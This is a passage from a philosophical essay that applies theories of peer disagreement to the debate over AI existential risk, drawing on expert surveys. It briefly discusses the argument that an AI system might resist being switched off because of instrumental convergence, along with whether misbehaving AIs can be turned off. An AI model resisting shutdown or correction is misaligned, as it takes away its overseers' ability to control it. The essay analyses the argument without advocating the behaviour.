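Bogardus doubts that you can set your reasoning aside and still use your memory of having checked it. He also points out that your friend might have made the same common-sense check, and $450 would still be wrong. In his view, you simply see that one person's share can't be larger than the bill, much as you see that 2 + 2 = 4. He may be right about the bill, but nobody simply sees that advanced AI will or won't cause a catastrophe. Christensen adds that people almost never dispute anything so plain, so a dispute suggests that something odd has happened. Well-qualified people often disagree about AI, and something odd, such as a practical joke, is rarely the best explanation.

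Christensen also explains why a long run of disagreements with one person can leave you more confident than a single disagreement does. He imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. You have good reason to trust yours because it came from a reputable publisher. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one true-or-false question, the chance that yours is right falls to about 60%. If it contradicts yours on 17 unrelated questions in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs, and you can be more than 99.9% sure of your first answer. But without the reputable publisher you would be bootstrapping, and if the 17 questions were connected, a single mistake could explain every contradiction.

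### Must you move towards your opponent?

Independence is a principle for evaluating a dissenter, and you need a further rule for how to revise your own view in response. Christensen compares two such rules. Under the first, you must move towards the dissenter's view unless you have independent reason to think you are better placed to judge. Under the second, you must move towards it to the extent that you have independent reason to think the dissenter is as well placed as you.

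The two rules differ when you meet a man in a tinfoil hat who tells you that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis has confirmed it. He disputes almost everything you believe, so if you set those beliefs aside, you can't show that you are saner. The first rule would have you give up most of your beliefs. The second lets you keep them, because you have no good independent reason to think he is reliable either. Christensen prefers the second rule. It implies that a critic of C with a long record of good judgement gives you more reason to reconsider than a stranger does. It also lets you keep your opinion when you know little about a dissenter, though knowing little about him doesn't justify calling him ignorant.

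Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks that Independence is false and so can't support conciliationism, the view that you should substantially revise your opinion when a peer disagrees. He imagines that you have moved into a flat where letters keep arriving for a former tenant, Adams. Priscilla, who sorts the post, believes Adams still lives there. You can ignore her opinion because you live there and have seen that Adams doesn't. Under Independence, you may say that you have more evidence than Priscilla, but you may not cite the evidence itself to discount her opinion. Lord compares this to a referee who lets you make the first remark but blows a whistle when you start the second.

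Christensen answers that people often confuse explaining why they may disregard an opinion with explaining how its holder went wrong. He says you may disregard Priscilla's opinion because she has never been inside the flat, and you can then cite what you have seen there to explain her mistake. He also describes a colleague, Wendy, who has the same weather data as you and an equally good record, but predicts a dry day when you predict rain. If citing your evidence were enough to dismiss Priscilla's opinion, citing the data would be enough to dismiss Wendy's, and it plainly isn't.

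I think Christensen has the better of this exchange, but little in the AI dispute depends on it. 

An engineer who has seen unpublished test results is in the same position as you are with Priscilla. On either view, he may give less weight to critics who haven't seen the results. Publishing them would be even better, because the critics might then change their minds.

Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers further counterexamples. Christensen discusses one in which Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn can't be trusted about where she is. Quinn, a stranger, then says that Peggy isn't there. Boris ignores Quinn, apparently by relying on the belief that Quinn disputes. Christensen replies that Boris needs only the fact that a source he knows to be reliable made both statements.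 People make similar claims about AI, such as that if the danger is real, those who profit from AI will be unable to see it. But they seldom have a source like Cho, whose reliability on the question both sides accept.

### The person who judged the evidence correctly

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favour his own. But he denies that people who reason from shared evidence should always treat their opinions this way. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20% for some hypothesis. One person says 20% and the other, who has misread the evidence, says 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. Kelly finds it plausible that the first person should move a little, but not that she should move as far as the second.

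Christensen accepts that the two are in different positions. The person at 80% has two reasons to lower his estimate, his colleague's opinion and the evidence he misread, so he is still at fault if he stops at 50%. The person at 20% has met misleading evidence, and responding to it is not a fault. She also can't count her own opinion as extra evidence for her conclusion, though an onlooker could.

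Kelly thinks you can explain what is wrong with dogmatism without Independence, by requiring people to consider all their evidence, including the fact that others disagree. Christensen replies with two maths tests. In the first, you know that the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of five letters, so you give C a 20% chance before reading the question. Then you see that the question is 2.5 × (9 − 3) and that C is 15, and the 20% no longer matters. In the second, you write down 15 and then learn that you have taken a drug that makes people get four-fifths of such sums wrong without noticing. Your confidence should fall to about 20%, even though the sum proves that the answer is 15, as in the first test. Christensen thinks Independence explains the difference, because the drug casts doubt on your ability to follow the proof.

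People on both sides of the AI dispute believe they have read the evidence correctly. Kelly may be right that whoever has done so is entitled to more confidence, but they can't use his view to find out which of them is mistaken.

### Trick questions

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving devised a subtler counterexample, which Christensen examines at length. In their example, you are taking a multiple-choice maths test that you know contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. On a problem about dice, you are about to choose C when you notice that it counts the 2 twice, so you choose A instead. Your friend, who is as good at these tests as you are, chooses C. It seems right to keep your answer and conclude that she fell for the decoy. But you know that C is a decoy only because of your reasoning about the dice, which Independence requires you to set aside.

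Christensen replies that you have another reason. When you seem to have spotted a decoy and your friend has chosen it, you are usually right, and you could have said so before the test began. Arsenault and Irving object that people don't think this way. You would just think that she had counted the 2 twice, and to be surer you would go over the dice again. Christensen answers that rechecking helps because an answer you reach twice is more likely to be right. Once you have grounds for trusting your reasoning, you may use it to say where she went wrong.

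To find out which reason entitled you to ignore your friend, he changes the test. Now half of the tricky questions have double decoys, which are correct answers that look like decoys to someone who is being clever. In the past, when you thought you had seen through a decoy and your friend chose it, she was right as often as you were. You reach the dice problem and again think that C counts the 2 twice, but this time you can't ignore her. Since your thought about the dice is the same in both tests, it must have been your record that entitled you to ignore her in the first one.

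Arsenault and Irving suggest that you may use your own reasoning if it explains why your friend went wrong. Christensen doubts that this is enough. Suppose the usual mistake on a test is forgetting to carry a 1, and your answer differs from your friend's by 10. You can point to the exact place where a forgotten 1 would produce her answer, but she can do the same for yours, and in the past you have each been right half the time. So your explanation of her mistake, however detailed, doesn't entitle you to ignore her.

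How much you should trust the feeling of having seen through a trick depends on how well you have told real tricks from imaginary ones in the past. Suppose one question in five has a decoy and you notice 80% of them. If you also imagine a decoy in 10% of the ordinary questions, two-thirds of the decoys you think you've found are real (0.16 / 0.24). If you imagine one in 40% of them, only a third are (0.16 / 0.48). Koriat (2017) reports that, on the results so far, test-takers don't spontaneously identify the tricky questions likely to make them overconfident, and asks whether a warning would help.

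People alarmed about AI argue that instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to stay on even if it has no survival instinct, since it can't reach its goal once it is off. They often think that their critics miss this because it is tempting to assume that a machine without such an instinct won't mind being turned off.

Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can follow that description, so we can use it to check whether a particular critic has missed the point. If he says only that computers don't fear death, he probably has, and it is fair to give his opinion about shutdown less weight. If he can state the argument and then objects that developers can train systems to accept being switched off, or that real systems don't pursue one goal so persistently, he has understood the point, though his answer may be wrong.

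Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a critic has missed the argument, so you ask him why an AI system might resist being switched off. Suppose also that 80% of people who have missed the argument talk about fear or malice, as do 5% of people who know it. If he gives that kind of answer, the chance that he has missed the argument rises to 0.40 / 0.425, or 94%. If he doesn't, it falls to 0.10 / 0.575, or 17%. Someone who reasons circularly treats the disagreement itself as proof that the critic has missed the argument, so no answer could lower their estimate while he still disagrees.

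Dismissive people suspect that worriers are fooled by human-like text, which is known as the ELIZA effect. A program trained on what people wrote will talk of wishes whether or not it has any, so a worrier who cites a chatbot's statement that it longs to be free as proof that it does has probably been taken in. One way to check is to ask whether she would be as worried about a system that could act but never wrote a word, like the one in Musk's example that manages a portfolio and starts a war. If she would, the text hasn't fooled her. She may also cite good writing as evidence of what a system can do, which is different from claiming that it has feelings.

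A dismissive person can also say that the argument about the off switch is the real decoy, because it feels like seeing past a naive idea but persuades only people who already imagine that a program wants things. An alarmed person can say the same of the remark about human-like text, which feels like seeing through an illusion but draws attention away from what the system does. This closely resembles Christensen's second test, except that nobody has an answer key for the earlier questions. Having had the insight therefore gives neither side a reason to ignore the other, and each has to look for signs that a particular opponent made the mistake.

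Discounting an opponent's view as confused becomes circular when the opponent shows no signs of confusion and the speaker keeps the diagnosis anyway. The speaker might say that the opponent would be worried if they had really grasped the argument, or that deep down they must be responding to the text. Even a correct diagnosis may have little bearing on the critic's conclusion, and it shows nothing about other critics. For example, a critic who is confused about off switches may think AI is safe mainly because he expects progress to stall, an opinion his confusion hardly affects.

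### What fails even without Independence

Philosophers who reject Independence still deny that you can dismiss someone who disagrees with you about P simply by reasoning that P is true. Lord imagines a student, Ben, who disagrees with his professor about the conclusion of a passage in an exam. The professor can point to the sentences that settle it. Ben replies that he understands why the professor reads it that way, but that he thinks otherwise, so the professor must be wrong. Lord calls this reply obviously objectionable. Kelly, as Christensen reports, agrees that it would be unreasonably dogmatic to tell an expert that P is true and that she must therefore be mistaken this time. In Kelly's view, once you add her opinion to your evidence, the evidence may no longer support P, which is the premise you needed to dismiss her.

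Defining understanding as acceptance of C does no better on these views. The definition adds no evidence for C, so it doesn't help Kelly's thinker, and it doesn't give Lord's professor a sentence to point to.

Even someone who has judged the evidence correctly also can't infer "she doesn't understand the subject" from "she is wrong." Kelly distinguishes a person's general competence from her performance on one occasion, and competent people sometimes misjudge evidence. If the evidence supports C, a believer who has read it correctly can conclude that D made a mistake about C, but he needs to know more about D to conclude that D is incompetent.

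The philosophers still disagree about whether a speaker who has excellent reasons for C may discount D because of those reasons. Lord allows this when the reasons are good enough, while Christensen requires some independent ground for trusting them. But if a speaker relies on his reasons, others can ask him to state them, and D can then reply.

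## Judging competence by agreement on related questions

The best defence of judging people by what they believe comes from Elga, and it relies on their opinions about related issues, not on the disputed belief itself. Elga needed it to defend his view that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Intelligent, well-informed friends disagree about almost every political and philosophical question, so his view seems to require everyone to suspend judgement about almost everything. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He answers that many of these friends are not your peers, however clever they are.

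### Ann and Beth

Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann thinks Beth is thoughtful, quick and honest. Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion and asks who would probably be right if they disagreed about it. They have also talked about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

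If Ann and Beth had disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could have judged Beth's skill at arithmetic from Beth's training and past results, without any opinion about the product. Moral and political questions are connected, so if Ann sets one aside, her opinions on related ones still affect how she judges Beth. Elga's example is moral, but he says a disputed factual claim would work too.

To show that this doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion, he asks you to think of a well-informed friend whose politics are the opposite of yours. Someone presents you both with a tricky political claim that is new to you. You don't yet know what you will decide, but you probably already expect to be the one who is right if you disagree.

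Suppose Ann and Beth have discussed ten linked yes-or-no questions and disagreed on eight, and Ann is 90% sure of each of her answers. She expects to be right about nine of them and expects Beth to be right about 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6. If Ann thinks Beth has the same 26% chance of being right about a new claim, Beth's opinion is less reliable than a coin toss, and her dissent counts in the claim's favour. If Ann was 80% confident in the claim, Beth's dissent would raise her confidence to 0.592 / 0.644, or about 92%. Elga accepts this result, saying that a friend's disagreement should make you more confident if she has been wrong often enough about allied issues.

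Beth, if she is equally sure of her own answers, can do the same sum and give Ann 2.6 out of ten.

### The ostrich objection

Elga's rule is to defer to people in proportion to how likely you think they are to be right if you disagree with them. He says that in practice this means deferring most to people who share your views on related questions. He raises the objection that this is an "ostrich-like policy" of listening only to those who already agree with you.

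He replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. His rule covers only how much weight to give the mere fact that someone disagrees, when you either haven't heard their reasons or don't find them compelling. Ann may give Beth's opinion no weight and still be persuaded by her arguments.

Elga also points out that not everyone follows their political or philosophical group on every question. If Beth had disagreed with Ann on only two of the ten linked questions, Ann would expect her to get 7.4 of them right, and Beth's dissent would lower Ann's confidence from 0.80 to 0.58. Elga thinks his view requires far more deference than most people show.

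Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, finds these replies unsatisfactory. He considers two friends who disagree about socialised healthcare, both well informed and able to answer each other's criticisms. Under Elga's rule, each can judge the other's opinions on similar policies mostly wrong and so keep their own view. The rule implies that you should change your mind over a small disagreement with an ally but needn't over a profound one with an opponent. Simpson thinks this is backwards, and calls it a "selective, self-serving dogmatism".

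Elga's ordering makes sense if you are worried about slips in reasoning. Someone who starts from your assumptions and reaches a different answer gives you good reason to check your steps, whereas an opponent may have started from different assumptions. But if one of your assumptions is false, your allies probably share it, and the people most likely to have noticed are those whose opinions the rule discounts most.

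### When the whole cluster is in dispute

A critic can also say that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those too. On this objection, Ann should treat all the disputed issues as one large question and set it aside before judging how good a judge Beth is. Elga replies that once Ann has set so much aside, there is no fact about how good a judge she thinks Beth is.

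Elga compares this to judging the singer Jennifer Lopez. If you know her both in person and from the tabloids, you can say what you think of her apart from the tabloid stories, but not apart from your beliefs that the Earth exists and that people have bodies, because too much else depends on those beliefs. Ann still has opinions about Beth's mathematics, manners and taste in films, but her view of whether skill in those things predicts good moral judgement is part of the ethical outlook she has set aside. Elga concludes that his view implies nothing about the cluster, so it doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement. He limits this to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only about abortion and a few neighbouring questions, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer.

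In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen doubts that Ann would have so little to go on. She still knows that Beth is human, intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. If Ann thinks these are the main qualities that help people answer hard questions, he suggests, she may have enough to judge Beth by. He also finds Elga's answer implausibly all-or-nothing. The pressure on two people to give way seems to fade gradually as their disagreement widens, but on Elga's account there is a fact about Ann's opinion of Beth until the disagreement reaches some point, and no such fact beyond it. Christensen instead proposes that a wider dispute leaves less common ground from which to judge an opponent, so the reasons for trusting her weaken little by little.

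Simpson agrees that some virtues carry over from one subject to another. He takes some friends' religious views more seriously than others', though he rejects them all, because he knows these friends to be especially thoughtful and well informed. If Elga is right and nothing is left to judge such a friend by, Simpson argues, you should withhold judgement about which of you is better placed, and you can't go back to treating her as the worse judge. Sherman likewise argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist* that being unable to assess people's judgement doesn't show that it is worse than yours.

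This seems right, and it exposes a gap in Elga's defence. Ann relies on her own views about souls and rights to call Beth a poor judge of abortion. When someone questions those views, Elga says only that Ann has no opinion about whether she or Beth is the better judge of the whole cluster. So Ann is entitled to say, "If I'm right about souls and rights, Beth is probably wrong about abortion," but she has no independent support for the unconditional claim that Beth is the worse judge.

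It is harder to say how confident Ann should be in her own view. Simpson thinks anyone who accepts Elga's starting point should move towards the middle, even if this threatens many of their important beliefs. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, thinks that goes too far. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you about every other moral question, another is on the opposite side of politics, and a third is a homicidal sociopath who rejects all your moral views. The first should trouble you most, because you have plenty of common ground on which to judge her reliable. You have almost none with the sociopath, so you have no good reason to think him your equal. Vavova adopts the rule that Christensen applied to the man in the tinfoil hat, that you have to give way only when you have good reason to think the other person is your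 equal.

But on Vavova's view, you can't call the sociopath your inferior on these grounds either, because that judgment would also require the common ground you lack. Her theory of disagreement doesn't cover his case, and whether you may keep your belief depends on how good your reasons were before you met him.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that if there is no fact about how reliable your opponent is, there should also be none about how confident you ought to be. Vavova answers that a theory of disagreement deals with only one kind of evidence. She compares it to the rule that your confidence should match the objective chances when you know them. When you don't, the rule doesn't apply, and you rely on your other evidence.

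Vavova's answer is more convincing, because an opponent you can't assess at all gives you very little evidence. But it lets Ann keep only the confidence that her original reasons justified, which may not be much on hard questions. Vavova says that where the evidence is murky and people have a lot at stake, a humble person should be close to agnostic even before anyone disagrees.

### The linked questions about AI

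The dispute about AI has its own cluster. The table gives the answers typical of each side, though plenty of people combine them differently.

| Linked question | Typical alarmed answer | Typical dismissive answer | What could bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems have goals of their own? | Yes, whether or not anyone intends it | No, they will remain tools | Tests of whether systems pursue aims that nobody gave them |
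| Will progress be fast? | Yes, perhaps too fast for people to react | No, or the effects will be slow | Dated forecasts |
| Can people correct a system after it makes errors? | Not reliably, once it is capable enough | Yes, as with other technology | Attempts to correct misbehaving systems, though only weaker ones |
| Do present methods lead to general intelligence? | Probably | No, something important is missing | Whether systems gain the abilities that critics say they lack |

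These answers tend to go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports this pattern among AI experts surveyed about similar statements.

Suppose Nadia believes that AI threatens human survival and Tom believes that the danger is negligible. Each sets that belief aside and considers the other's answers to the four linked questions. Tom expects AI to remain a tool, progress to slow down, engineers to fix faults as they appear, and current methods to reach a dead end. Nadia thinks he is wrong about all four, so she concludes that he would probably be wrong about the danger too and that he is not her peer. Tom thinks Nadia mistakes programs for creatures, extrapolates from a few good years, forgets how engineering works and overrates language models, so he concludes that she is not his peer.

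Neither Nadia nor Tom has argued in the plain circle, because neither used the conclusion about danger to judge the other. Both have followed Elga's rule correctly. If each is 85% sure of each answer, Nadia expects that she got 3.4 of the four questions right and Tom got 0.6, while Tom expects the reverse.

Some of the four disagreements may also depend on each other. Someone who thinks present methods lead to general intelligence will tend to expect it sooner, so a single mistake could account for two of Tom's supposed errors, or two of Nadia's.

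A more serious difficulty is that most of the linked questions are steps in the argument about danger. In Christensen's similar case about the restaurant bill, you calculate your share as $42.87 and round it to $43, while your friend says $45. You can't use the $42.87 to dismiss her answer, even though she never mentioned that figure, because it is part of the calculation in dispute. If she accepts the $42.87 and still says $45, you can use it against her. As a rough first attempt, Christensen suggests setting aside the steps you have reason to think the other person disputes and keeping the rest.

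By this standard, which is stricter than Elga's, Nadia can't judge Tom less competent for denying that AI will have goals of its own if she fears AI partly because she thinks it will. His denial only shows where they disagree. But if Tom accepted her answers to all four questions and still saw no danger, she could ask him to explain how a fast-improving system with its own goals, which nobody can correct, would be safe. She can also judge him by his opinions on questions that are not steps in her argument. If Tom has repeatedly said that AI would not manage some task within five years, and it has managed each one within two, that record counts against his judgement about AI, even if AI turns out to be harmless.

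Elga also applies his rule to your own earlier opinions. You should give them considerable weight if your outlook has changed only slightly, but little weight if you have been through a conversion or an intellectual upheaval. If enough of Hinton's other views about AI changed when he became alarmed in 2023, the rule permits him to largely disregard his earlier calm. It also permits a sceptic who still holds the views Hinton gave up to disregard Hinton's later alarm.

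### What separates this from the plain circle

A circular dismissal leaves no way for a dissenter to qualify as competent, but under Elga's rule, people who share your answers to the linked questions and still reject your conclusion do qualify, and their dissent should count heavily. Christiano comes close to being such a dissenter for Yudkowsky, because he shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook but is less sure of disaster. Under Elga's rule, Yudkowsky would have to give Christiano's lower estimate of the danger considerable weight. For someone who dismisses the danger, the corresponding dissenter is Marcus, who shares the sceptics' doubts about neural networks but still worries about AI, partly because of misinformation.

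The linked judgements also give the other person a specific claim to answer. If a critic says "Tom thinks engineers will be able to correct any system that goes wrong, and I think he's mistaken", Tom knows what he would have to defend. He may reply that he never said "any system", and that he expects failures to begin small. He couldn't answer "Tom doesn't understand AI" this way, because it doesn't specify which of his views is wrong.

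Both sides can also come to recognise that some of the judgements were wrong. Suppose events settle one of the four questions in Tom's favour. Nadia should now expect him to be right about 1 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.45 of the four, against 2.55 for her. If the mistake also leads her to lower her confidence in her other three answers to 70%, the expected scores become 1.9 for Tom and 2.1 for her. She should then consider him nearly her peer because of one result, although he hasn't changed his mind about anything.

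Events won't settle all four questions as clearly. If engineers can correct today's systems, Tom will take this as a good sign, while Nadia will say that a system too weak to resist correction shows little about one that could resist. They may also disagree about which successes matter. Nadia may think that people who have forecast AI's progress well understand where it is heading, while Tom may put more trust in people who have made unreliable machines reliable. Elga noticed the same problem with Ann, whose opinion about which abilities make someone a good moral judge was itself part of her ethics.

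But people who disagree about AI are seldom as far apart as Ann and Beth, let alone Vavova's sociopath. Nadia and Tom agree about what existing systems have done, how to run an experiment, and what it means for a forecast to fail. Each can also find out whether the other is honest, well read and willing to admit mistakes. With this much common ground, neither can claim that there is no fact about how good a judge the other is. If that common ground doesn't favour either of them as the better judge, each should become less confident.

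### Why your peers will mostly agree with you

Elga observes that people who agree with you about closely linked questions will very often agree with you about the disputed one, so the people you count as peers will tend to share your views. He welcomes this because it explains how you can respect your peers' opinions without giving up most of your own. But the same tendency undermines the claim that "the informed people agree" when the speaker has used linked beliefs to decide who is informed.

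Suppose 1,000 people pass a neutral test of knowledge about AI. Half of them share Nadia's answers to the linked questions, and 90% of that half think, as she does, that AI threatens human survival. The other half share Tom's answers, and only 10% of them think so. The 1,000 are therefore evenly divided about the danger. But if Nadia and Tom each count only the 500 who share their linked views as informed, both can truthfully report that 90% of the people they consider competent agree with them. An outsider who hears only one of them will think the question is nearly settled.

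Nadia could report her finding more accurately by saying that 90% of the people who share her views about goals, speed, correction and present methods also share her fear. This suggests that the fear goes naturally with those views, but it gives Tom no reason to adopt them. The figure would be more informative if it surprised her. If she had expected 90% and found only 60%, then 200 people she had already accepted as competent would not share her fear, which would suggest that the danger doesn't follow from her other beliefs as readily as she had thought.

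## Whether people who learn the arguments come to agree

"If you understood, you would agree" is both an accusation and a testable prediction. One test is to measure people's knowledge separately from their opinions, then compare the opinions of the better and worse informed. A more demanding test is to teach people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Researchers have tried both with AI risk.

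### Familiarity and concern

Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Four of the terms came from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that capable AI will protect itself and seek power. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Another 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, a figure Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it at all.

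People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

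With these figures, you can work out how much a person's opinion reveals about their knowledge. Before you hear what a respondent thinks, there is a 77% chance that they don't know scalable oversight well. If they then say that we can always turn AIs off, the chance rises to

(0.77 × 0.41) / (0.77 × 0.41 + 0.23 × 0.15) = 0.316 / 0.350, or about 90%.

So agreeing that we can always turn AIs off is some evidence that a person doesn't know the term well. But people who don't agree still have about a 70% chance of not knowing it well. Since most people on either side of the question didn't know the term well, anyone who disqualifies sceptics for this would have to disqualify most of the other respondents too.

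The percentages are based on few people. Only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, and the percentages fit 3 people out of 20 (15%) and 27 out of 66 (41%). The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average on the off switch was too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight, as seems likely, they made up about a third of the familiar group. Without them, 3 of the remaining 13 agreed (23%), and two more people agreeing would have nearly closed the gap. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which supported the survey.

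A larger sample would not solve every problem, because Field took the safety terms from two reviews of the safety literature, and people alarmed about AI wrote much of that literature. Someone who reads a little of it and is unconvinced has less reason to continue, and may never reach coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Most respondents (77%) knew this term at most by name. As with the private languages that Hanson described, people may learn the terms because they are already worried, or an interest in the far future may lead them both to worry and to read.

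People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, so someone who had read one blog post could have claimed to know a term well.

A dismissive author could have used the same survey to argue that alarm comes from not knowing how AI works. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning and engineering concepts, and the safety researchers were weakest on difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a way of representing dependencies among many variables. But that conclusion would be no better supported than Field's, since it rests on the same few people, and nobody has shown that knowing about Markov random fields helps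 anyone judge whether AI will escape human control. Anyone who chooses the terms for such a test is taking a position on which expertise is relevant.

Field also asked respondents to name the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. Another named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans. Either might have failed the test of understanding if the other had written it.

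### What "experts think" depends on the question

In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a danger is both real and exaggerated, but a writer could use the survey to report either that experts are worried or that many experts think the worry is overblown.

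*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which few respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers to take part. About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 free-text answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparable catastrophes, accounted for 3.4%.

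In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the survey question was only about each person's greatest worry. A researcher who thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of destroying humanity, but is certain it will spread lies, might well write "misinformation". Similarly, only 7.1% named jobs, but that doesn't show that the other 92.9% are unconcerned about unemployment.

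The result also depends on how the team divided up the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to as much as 12%, which is more than malicious use alone. But some of these answers had nothing to do with extinction, and the team may have counted some in two categories. The combined figure is also well below the nearly 25% of answers that mentioned some form of bad or careless use. So the survey is good evidence that most researchers think first of something other than a machine takeover. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control.

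AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked for a probability instead and got a different impression of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 authors from top AI venues. The group asked several questions about extreme outcomes, including how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. These results are compatible with the UCL survey.

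O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes such as extinction in four different wordings, three of which produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't show that people who publish AI papers can estimate the chance of extinction well, and O'Donovan and colleagues are right to doubt that they can.

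Survey results also depend on who is asked and who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, who complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work, and she suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The UCL team surveyed a broader group, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it in their work. That is a sensible sample for finding out what worries people who study or use AI, but many of them may never have looked into the arguments about extinction.

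Rankings can change even when the respondents come from one panel. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 when all the experts named their top three concerns for the next five years, but twentieth when experts rated how severe each risk was. The exercises also differed in scope, since experts chose their top concerns from the whole list but rated severity only for risks in their own field.

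None of these surveys tested whether respondents could state the case for or against catastrophe. Like Etzioni's poll on when to expect superintelligence, they are evidence of what people in the field believe, but they can't show what people believe once they know the arguments. The UCL survey does show that certain beliefs about AI tend to go together. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

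*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that the researchers also tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's mistrust of a technology to ignorance. More of them named the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4%) than named existential risk. One wrote that people fail to recognise that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods", a standard that would count Hinton among those who don't understand AI.

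### Hearing the case

Field also tried teaching respondents. He randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings, then asked about the nine statements again. Three of the readings were an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem, an old warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, left out general intelligence and extinction and served as the comparison. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

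Someone alarmed about AI can fairly reply that nobody learns a subject in under five minutes, the time Field told people the reading would take. With four readings and fewer than 90 people, he could also have missed a modest effect. But Field's correlation looks like weaker evidence that sceptics haven't heard the case, since reading a little of it from Russell didn't noticeably change their minds.

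A longer presentation did change people's estimates, at least for an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after answers from 89 of them. These respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

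The table shows how many people changed their estimates, grouped by how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

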